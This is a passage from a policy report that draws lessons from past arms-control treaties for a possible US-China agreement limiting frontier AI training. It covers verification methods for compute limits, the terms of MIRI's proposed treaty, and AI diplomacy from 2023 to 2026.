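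Japan's government also changed while the treaty was in force. Party politicians led it for most of the 1920s, but by 1934 military officers had far more power. Nationalists called Japan's lower ratio a humiliation, and in 1930 one of them shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, after he accepted further naval limits. The Depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria probably did more to bring the officers to power. But an unequal agreement can still help hardliners by giving them a grievance. An AI agreement that fixed today's shares of the largest supercomputers would hold China to about a fifth of the American level, far below Japan's 60%.

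The Washington treaty's exit terms worked because the notice period was long compared with the time the other parties needed to respond. A government that withdrew from a limit on AI training might need only months to train a forbidden model if it already had the chips. Its rivals would need enough notice to restart their own work, or a rule that let them keep the necessary computers ready.

### The Soviet programme behind the Biological Weapons Convention

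The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, just as it began massively expanding a germ weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and nearly 50 research institutes and factories. The civilian facilities worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and Biopreparat, which posed as an ordinary pharmaceutical organisation. Estimates of the workforce range from about 40,000 to 65,000.

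The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax accidentally escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not know the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence that year.

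The Soviet violation is a much better example for R Street than the naval treaty. R Street exaggerates when it writes that the compliant countries "never saw the defection coming", since the Americans had voiced suspicions by 1980. It also lists Iraq and South Africa as countries that did the same, although Iraq had only signed the convention and did not ratify it until 1991. Neither point changes the main fact that the Soviet Union broke the agreement on an enormous scale for almost two decades.

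But the treaty did little to cause the imbalance. Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) refers to the "pre-1969" American programme. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want poorer countries to follow the American example. Without the convention, the Soviet Union would probably still have had its programme and the United States would still not have had one. An American president could have restarted work more easily, but he would have needed to know of a reason to do so.

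Some Soviet participants later claimed they had believed the Americans were cheating too, which inspections might have corrected. But most of the available testimony comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers, who were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Their testimony is therefore better evidence of the programme's size than of the leadership's motives.

A hidden breach of an AI agreement could do more damage than the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons program did. A halt to frontier AI would require the United States to give up something it values highly, whereas it barely wanted the germ weapons it gave up. A government could also use a secretly trained model immediately, but the Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in a war with the West.

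The Soviet case also suggests that leaks are unlikely to expose a secret programme quickly. If about 9,000 scientists worked on the programme for 17 years before Pasechnik defected, that is one such defection per 153,000 scientist-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 researchers would have less than a 1% chance of exposure by a defector in its first year. The true chance is probably higher because Chinese AI researchers, unlike Soviet weapons scientists, can travel and have colleagues abroad, but it would be unwise to rely on defectors alone.

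R Street attributes the failures of the naval treaty and the germ weapons ban to the difficulty of verification and how little states lose by defecting. That explanation fits the germ weapons ban, but Japan gave two years' written notice before leaving the naval treaty. The remedy for the ban is therefore inspections, while the remedy for the treaty lies in its exit terms. R Street's advice to sign nothing binding would follow only if neither remedy could work for AI.

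### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

Some agreements benefit a regime most when it signs them. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany after the First World War to a small coastal navy with no submarines. In March 1935, Adolf Hitler announced that he was rebuilding the army in breach of the treaty. Britain, France and Italy jointly condemned him in April. In June, without consulting the other two, Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45%, and Germany could claim equality if it thought the situation required it.

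Hitler had got a leading author of the Treaty of Versailles to accept that its naval terms no longer applied, and had divided the three governments that had just condemned him. He reportedly called it the happiest day of his life. At home, he could show that defiance had won concessions that earlier German governments had failed to get through negotiation.

In return, Britain got a ceiling that hardly constrained Germany, because German shipyards would have needed years to reach 35%. When Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, the German surface fleet was still well below the limit. Germany had also understated the size of its new battleships, including the *Bismarck*.

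The historian Joseph Maiolo has defended the British navy's reasoning. The admirals expected Germany to rearm whatever they did, and wanted it to build a conventional surface fleet that Britain knew how to defeat. On that view, Britain gave up only a legal ban that nobody was going to enforce. This defence covers the naval consequences but does not answer the charge that Britain helped Hitler politically. The effect of that help can't be separated from the effect of his later successes, such as sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936.

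In 1935, Britain agreed to let Germany build a larger navy than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Proposals to invite China into an AI agreement differ because no treaty now forbids China to train large models. The closest parallel would be a deal that lifted chip controls in return for a ceiling that China could not reach anyway.

### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people (over 1,400 by the American count). The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened to bomb it. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and in September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this treaty has a permanent inspectorate.

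Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and by January 2016 contractors and an American naval team had destroyed them all. No bombing campaign could have done this as safely. The agreement constrained Assad because he could no longer use those chemicals as weapons.

He also kept or rebuilt some capacity. Government helicopters dropped chlorine, which has ordinary uses and which Syria did not have to declare. International investigators found that the Syrian air force killed about 90 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate that November. In 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma. The convention's members imposed a mild penalty in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights.

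The disarmament also meant that foreign governments that had been calling for Assad to go now needed him to stay in control for at least a few months. His officials had to list the weapons, his soldiers had to guard the convoys to the port, and his government had to hold the roads. Opposition leaders felt betrayed because the threatened strikes did not take place.

It is less clear that the agreement kept Assad in power. American officials had promised only a very limited strike, and the strikes they carried out in 2017 and 2018, after later gas attacks, did not bring him down. Russia's air campaign from 2015 and the fighters sent by Iran and Hezbollah did far more to keep him in power, and when that help weakened, rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The agreement did raise his standing, but probably only briefly compared with the eleven years he remained in office.

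### The Helsinki Final Act and the dissidents

An agreement can also help a regime's opponents. In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and 32 European states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration and not a binding treaty. Leonid Brezhnev wanted it because the signatories promised to respect Europe's existing frontiers, including those Soviet armies had drawn in 1945. Western governments insisted on adding promises about human rights, family visits and the flow of information.

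Western critics considered the agreement a gift to Moscow, while Soviet leaders had doubts about its human rights clauses. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Soviet newspapers then printed the agreement's entire text.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to report on whether the Soviet government was complying with the Helsinki Final Act. Similar groups followed in other Soviet republics. In January 1977 more than 200 Czechoslovaks signed Charter 77, which cited the Final Act and asked their government to obey it. The states that signed the Final Act had agreed to hold review conferences, so Western diplomats could raise the dissidents' reports with Soviet officials every few years.

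The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Final Act gave scattered activists a common standard and helped lead to the end of communist rule. The historian Sarah Snyder has traced how these activists worked with Western politicians and diplomats. She finds that their combined pressure helped to free political prisoners and ease emigration by the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. Even Dobrynin, a Soviet official, came to see the document as a manifesto for dissidents.

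The historian Stephen Kotkin, by contrast, argues that organised opposition was tiny everywhere except Poland, and that communist governments fell because their own establishments were bankrupt and had lost the will to rule. The early record also supports the sceptics' view. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 arrests had forced his group to disband. The Final Act seems to have shaped what dissidents asked for and how foreigners helped them, but until Gorbachev changed policy, it had much less effect on whether the police left them alone.

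Chinese activists tried something similar in 2008, when more than 300 people signed Charter 08, modelled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. It noted that China had signed international human rights covenants. The authorities censored it, and a court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, to 11 years in prison. He fell fatally ill while serving his sentence. So a surveillance clause in an AI agreement would give Chinese citizens little protection at present, though it might matter more under a later leader who wanted something from the West.

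### Russia and the UN cybercrime convention

In the other cases a regime gained from being accepted as a party, but with the cybercrime treaty Russia wanted to write the rules. It had rejected the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that European and other countries agreed in 2001, and objected in particular to a provision that it thought weakened its control over evidence on its territory. In 2017 it sent the UN General Assembly its own draft. Two years later, as Gullo and Rodriguez record, Russia, China, Iran and six other governments sponsored a resolution to begin negotiations. The resolution passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *New UN Cybercrime Treaty*. The Russian Foreign Ministry welcomed it as a gain for states' "digital sovereignty".

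Russia secured the UN cybercrime treaty it had sought, but without most of the broad scope it proposed. Its draft covered almost any offence involving technology, including vaguely defined "extremist" activity, according to *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026). Western governments had opposed the negotiations, but they joined them and rejected most of these provisions. The final text mostly covers ordinary cybercrimes, such as breaking into computers, and largely follows the Budapest Convention.

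Human rights clauses were the last big dispute over the UN cybercrime convention. Iran tried to delete the provision that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, but lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*. India, a democracy, voted with Iran and Russia. Egypt wanted to cut the list of specific freedoms, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime* reports that Russia complained the text was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards". The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, according to UN Geneva's *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024).

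Rights groups object mainly to the rules on sharing evidence. Governments must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each government sets its own sentences, so a country that jails critics for five years can ask other countries for those critics' messages. Human Rights Watch warns in *Next Steps for Mitigating Harm in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) that a country could end up helping to prosecute a journalist for work that its own law protects. It adds that the convention has no way to suspend governments that abuse it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that most of the investigative powers are compulsory while each state decides how to apply the safeguards.

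*Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills*, by the American free speech group FIRE, notes that a government requesting help can ask for secrecy, so the person under investigation may never find out. FIRE also expects governments to raise sentences for speech above four years to qualify for help. It cites a Malaysian bill with up to seven years in prison for some manipulated content, which critics fear could cover satire. The bill's timing suggests that the treaty influenced it, but Malaysia may have wanted such a law anyway.

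The convention's text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), gives a reluctant government more ways to refuse than these warnings suggest:

| Provision | What it allows or requires | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 24 | Domestic safeguards must protect human rights and include proportionality | Court review and remedies apply only "as appropriate" |
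| Article 40(8) | A state may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law | It may also choose to help |
| Article 40(21) | A state may refuse to protect its sovereignty, security or other essential interests | Refusal is optional |
| Article 40(22) | A state need not help if a request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, among other grounds | It needs "substantial grounds" for believing this |

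If two countries already have a treaty on legal assistance, its rules normally apply instead of those in Article 40. A democracy that checks requests carefully can therefore refuse to help an autocracy pursue a dissident. The danger is greater when both countries are autocracies, because neither has much reason to refuse, and when a democracy lacks the staff to examine the requests it receives.

The convention is not yet in force, so none of this has happened under it. Seventy-two governments signed when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. By July 2026 the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* listed 79 signatories, including the European Union. India, Indonesia and Norway were among those that joined in September, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime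 Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by early December, but only three of the 40 required had ratified. The United States had not signed.

The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all authoritarian. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that each has opted out of the clause that lets other parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Citing Islamic law and its social values, Qatar also rejected some of the treaty's most widely supported articles, which cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It kept the rules on sharing evidence.

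Russia may still get more of what it wanted, because governments will discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate an additional protocol to the convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that Russia has proposed new offences covering extremism, historical content, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence that new offences are needed. Governments are deadlocked over how far outside groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the convention, including whether those groups may mention particular countries.

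Pavlova and colleagues say Russia's potential gains from the convention are limited because most of the electronic evidence investigators need is in the United States and a few allied countries, and nobody can use the convention to demand it from governments that stay out. They also worry that Russia and China might fund training for poorer countries if Western donors do not.

### What decided the outcomes

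The agreements differed in who could check them, how a party could leave, who wrote them and what citizens could do with them.

| Agreement | Inspections | Terms of exit | Who shaped the text | Use to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | None, but battleships were hard to hide | Two years' notice, ending it for all | Mainly the United States | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Three months' notice | Britain, then the two superpowers | None |
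| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | None | No exit clause | Germany proposed the 35% ratio | None |
| Syria's disarmament | International inspectors | 90 days' notice | The United States and Russia set the timetable | Little |
| Helsinki Final Act | None, but regular review conferences | Not legally binding | Both blocs, by consensus | Dissidents cited it |
| UN cybercrime convention | None | One year's notice | Russia began it, and Western states changed it | Depends on access to its meetings |

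Who drafted a treaty mattered less than it first appears, because an autocracy that proposes a text still needs others to accept it. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) notes that China and Russia also drafted a treaty against weapons in space, in 2008 and again in 2014, but it won little support. Germany got the naval ratio it asked for in 1935, when Britain negotiated alone, whereas the Russian cybercrime draft changed most after its opponents joined the talks. The cybercrime case is an argument against boycotting Chinese proposals on AI, although joining also gave Russia's process legitimacy.

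Citizens could use the Helsinki Final Act because their government had published it, because it promised them something specific, and because foreign diplomats met regularly to discuss whether the government had kept that promise. An AI agreement about chips and training runs would not naturally contain a promise to citizens, but negotiators could still require governments to publish the terms.

Inspections constrained Assad more than any unverified promise could have, but they also made foreign governments depend on his cooperation. An AI agreement with inspections would probably do the same in China, where foreign inspectors could count chips only while the Communist Party let them in. Critics who want strict verification but don't want to give the party any standing may therefore have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

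## Technical studies of whether AI limits could be verified in a closed state

Inspectors could weigh Syria's chemicals and measure Iran's uranium, but they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a forbidden model. Engineers have proposed other ways to check, but their evidence comes from design studies rather than field trials. In these studies, researchers describe a method, look for ways to defeat it and estimate how long it would take to build. This can expose flaws in a method, but only a trial against a determined opponent could show that it works.

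*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent "layers", but that a state could probably get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. The study draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts on subjects such as computer security, hardware and international relations. The researchers asked the experts to find errors in the designs or answer technical questions, and did not poll them on whether verification would work. RAND, an American research organisation, published the study as a working paper before formal peer review.

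### Six layers of checks

A government could break a limit on AI in four ways: lying about what its declared chips did, openly declaring forbidden work and hoping nobody noticed, running secret work on declared chips, or hiding some chips. Each layer of verification has to cover all four, because a cheater will choose the method least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch hidden chips only 20% of the time and the other three kinds of cheating 95% of the time, a sensible cheater would hide chips and face a risk of about 20%.

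| Layer | What it checks | What the host state must allow | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Whether signed records of the chips' work match the rules | Approved chips, and inspections for tampering | Some features exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Devices on its networks that both sides have vetted | Needs development, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
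| Power and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Sensors in data centres, and reruns of samples of its work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of violations | Private contact between staff and foreign officials | Available now, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Access to staff | Available now, but of uncertain effect |
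| National intelligence | Anything that spies, intercepts or hacking can reveal | Nothing | Already in use, but of uncertain effect |

Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved basic software, could make chips keep signed records of how they produced each model. Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on data that the owner keeps hidden, could let a foreign government test a model without seeing it. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests using this technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot did not show whether the method would withstand a state's attempt to break it.

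Security features in chips have a mixed record against attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to chips already in use. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, and power sensors help estimate the chips' total computation. Trusted computers then rerun random pieces of the operator's declared work. If the results do not match those the operator claimed, or the declared work is too small to explain the electricity used, the chips were probably doing undeclared work.

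Power readings are imprecise, however, so they could fail to reveal a small forbidden run. Suppose an agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of that size needs about 29,000 chip-days, such as 1,000 chips working for 29 days. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides a million chip-days every 100 days, so the run would use only about 3% of its capacity over that period, and sensors with a 5% error could miss it.

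For this reason, Baker and colleagues mostly limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would do about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling in this example. Network taps and features inside the chips might eventually detect smaller violations, but power sensors probably would not.

The other layers depend on how hard it is to keep hundreds of people quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. These lists probably omit the people who build and maintain the data centres.

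Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the devices. A state that wanted to break the chips' security features would need specialists to find a flaw, tamper with the chips or slip a compromised design into a factory, and any of those specialists might reveal the attempt. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to a chip's design. Devices can detect a project even when its staff are few and loyal. The devices will matter more if AI takes over much of the engineering, because fewer people will then know what a laboratory is doing.

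### A state that spends billions on cheating

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the cheater is a state with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on defeating verification. They want checks that make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. They also assume the major powers want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to act after the September 2001 attacks.

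Companies train their largest models in a few big data centres because that is efficient. A state trying to avoid notice could split the work among many small sites instead. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory and rely less on searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. A register of chips and their owners could be ready within a year, although governments would struggle to find all the millions of chips already sold.

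Some checks would reveal little about what the chips are computing. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only answer questions. Inspectors could therefore let each group of 128 chips keep its fast internal connections but limit its outside connection to a speed that is enough for text but too slow for training a model across groups. They would need to examine the equipment but not the code. A government that suspects inspectors of spying should find this easier to accept than a search of its programs.

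Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build the check into the equipment by placing a small secure processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, limit which other chips it connects to, or stop it from running without a current licence. The processor is simpler than an AI chip, so engineers could make it more secure and fit it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that checks a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

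The host state would have to let technicians handle its chips, and each side would need proof that the other had not hidden a backdoor in the processor. A party that controlled the licences could switch off another country's AI, so some designs require several parties to approve a shutdown.

An estimate from early 2024 put chip mechanisms able to resist a competent state two to five years away. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then, so they expected the work to take another two to five years. Funding is small compared with the threat. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexible guarantees in 2024 and $2–10 million announced in 2025 for chip mechanisms in general. A state that spent even $2 billion on cheating would outspend these grants more than a hundredfold.

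### The terms of MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI's proposal to halt work on superintelligence is a useful test of these methods because Scher and colleagues wrote most of its rules as treaty text. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
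| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approved methods, advance reports and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared and monitored sites, within 120 days |
| Research | Bans or monitoring for work on more efficient training, training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips |
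| Inspections of suspected sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |

The agreement would ban training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for safe applications such as medical technology. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the work.

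Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing and in person, and they could ask to see all the code and data. An inspector from either country could therefore stop a company's project in the other. Governments that hesitate to open a military base to a rival might be just as reluctant to accept these terms.

The rules for suspected sites have a serious weakness, because the US-China executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto action under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft also lets each country use its own intelligence services to check compliance, and refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. But the other country might still have to decide how to respond without knowing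 what was at the site.

### The limits in numbers

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI. If training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time a training run takes is then

time in seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

For each cluster size, the table shows the time needed to reach the 10^24 ceiling and Scher and colleagues' judgment of how hard the cluster would be to find.

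| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | Difficult |

The most worrying case at the start is a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, because it could reach the ceiling in a month and inspectors might not find it. Sixteen chips would be much too slow, although the result depends on the assumed speed. Scher and colleagues get two years instead of five because they assume 50% efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

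The limit on further training is easier to break. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the slower assumption and about ten weeks on the faster one. A group could therefore take a powerful, publicly released model and train it beyond the legal limit on a cluster small enough to escape routine monitoring.

Better methods would weaken all these limits. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, the figures for the capability that 10^24 FLOP buys at the start would change as follows:

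| Years after the start | FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 200 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |

A few months later, the compute needed to train such a model would fall below 10^22 FLOP, so anyone could train one without reporting it. To prevent this, the parties would have to cut both the FLOP limits and the permitted cluster size by two thirds every year. The head of the technical body could make an urgent cut for 30 days, but after that either the United States or China could veto it, and a government benefiting from the old limits would have a reason to do so.

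The restrictions on research are meant to slow this process. If they reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the requirement would take about 11 years, instead of a little over four, to fall to 10^22 FLOP. But a single discovery could undo much of that delay. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would reduce the time on 16 chips from five years to about 250 days.

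Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can permanently prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and give societies time to prepare before others can build them too. A decades-long halt would need the research restrictions to work very well, and those are the hardest rules to check because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method.

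### What a closed society changes

Whistleblowing is the verification method that a closed state weakens most. Encrypted messages do not protect someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the police have already compromised. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host state regularly send the relevant employees to a nearby building that the other side has secured. If every visit lasted the same time, an employee with something to report would not stand out. This would hide the conversation, but the police could still question everyone who had known about the secret project afterwards, and no independent court would protect the people they questioned.

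Scher and colleagues' draft bans retaliation and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe passage. Whistleblowers can use that offer only if they can leave the country, and China can stop them, as it stopped the executives of Manus. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. In a closed state this would put an official in the room, and few researchers would admit to secret work in front of one. The private visits would be a better model for these interviews.

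Without a free press, outsiders also learn less from news reports, company statements and local complaints about a new building. Financial audits are weaker too, because a state that controls the banks and companies can forge accounts that agree with one another.

Intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to find most smaller ones through sales records, reporting laws and police work, with foreign inspectors watching. A police state might be very good at finding chips hidden by a private company, but if the government were hiding them, the same police would help conceal them. An American government could also try this, but it would run a greater risk of exposure by an employee, a journalist or a court.

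Other checks depend much less on political freedom:

- **Chip supply.** Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Foreign governments can track these chips before they reach a closed state. They cannot do this for chips that China makes itself unless inspectors have access to Chinese factories.
- **Power use.** The largest data centres have a visible footprint and draw a great deal of electricity, whatever the press may report. Sensors inside a building give more detail, but the government has to let them in and leave them alone.
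- **National intelligence.** Spying needs no permission, and it exposed the secret programmes in Libya and Syria. But it is harder in a country that watches its own scientists closely, and a small, carefully vetted team may give spies little to find.

Devices attached to chips require the government's consent, but they don't rely on its citizens being honest. Baker and colleagues designed them for cases in which a government directs the chip designer, manufacturer, data centre and user to collude, which describes a one-party state well. The devices are hard to build partly because engineers can't make their usual assumption that at least one of these companies is honest.

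An invented example shows why the current absence of the three technical layers matters. Suppose each of the six layers independently has a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, which gives them an 88% chance together. If a closed society reduces the chances for whistleblowing and interviews to 5% each, the total falls only to 78%. Without the three technical layers, the total is 66% in an open society and 37% in a closed one. The loss in a closed state would probably be larger in practice because the real layers are not fully independent. A government that can silence its engineers can also use them to tamper with devices.

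The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheater could gain, but 37% would deter only a government that expected to lose more from discovery than it could win. Timing is also a problem for a limit on China, because its growing chip industry makes foreign tracking of its chip supply less useful, while the devices that could replace that tracking are still years away.

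## AI diplomacy with China, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, China has agreed to statements of principle on AI, government talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Like the United States, it has also refused some texts. None of the AI agreements it has joined contains a limit that foreign monitoring devices could be used to check, so China has not yet had to decide whether to allow such devices into its data centres.

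### From Bletchley to the first government talks

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

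China attended the first day and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out shared principles. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of friendly governments that did not include China, and they agreed with leading companies to help test new models before release.

The declaration calls for safe AI and international cooperation, but it sets no limits, deadlines or reporting requirements. It led to more summits and to an international scientific report on AI safety, for which China nominated an adviser. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign a ministerial statement in which other governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.

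That same month, American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to steady the overall relationship, as climate talks had once done. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

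### Military AI and nuclear weapons

In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a conference in South Korea. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint, even though it was not legally binding. One clause called for human control over the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Two months later, in Peru, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their affirmation was narrower than the blueprint because it did not mention the warnings and analysis that lead up to the decision. A human would still control the decision if a general fired because a faulty program reported an incoming attack.

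The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the statement required no new American policy. It was China's first public promise of this kind, but the Communist Party insists on strict control of its armed forces and probably never wanted to let a computer launch missiles. Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's command software. The statement reassured each side about the other's stated policy, but there is no sign that it constrained either.

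China's refusal to endorse the blueprint is weak evidence that authoritarian states are especially likely to avoid such texts. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. At the next conference on military AI, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document.

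### China's action plan and its proposed organisation

In July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. It calls for a widely recognised framework for AI safety, a central role for the United Nations, and more help for developing countries. These proposals do not limit China's own laboratories. At a conference in Shanghai on the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed creating a World AI Cooperation Organization.

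By July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. According to Tanner and colleagues, the organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. That description sounds more like helping countries use AI than supervising the companies that build it.

Many governments want such help. The organisers of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' technical capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country may therefore join China's organisation for training or equipment without accepting Beijing's views on how to govern AI.

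The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, has called China's proposals a "governance offensive". The United States has also been recruiting partners, and 34 other countries joined it in signing a statement in favour of AI growth at its Pax Silica summit in June 2026. But it sent only working-level officials to the United Nations dialogue, which left China more room to present itself as the champion of global rules.

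### The Beijing and Washington summits

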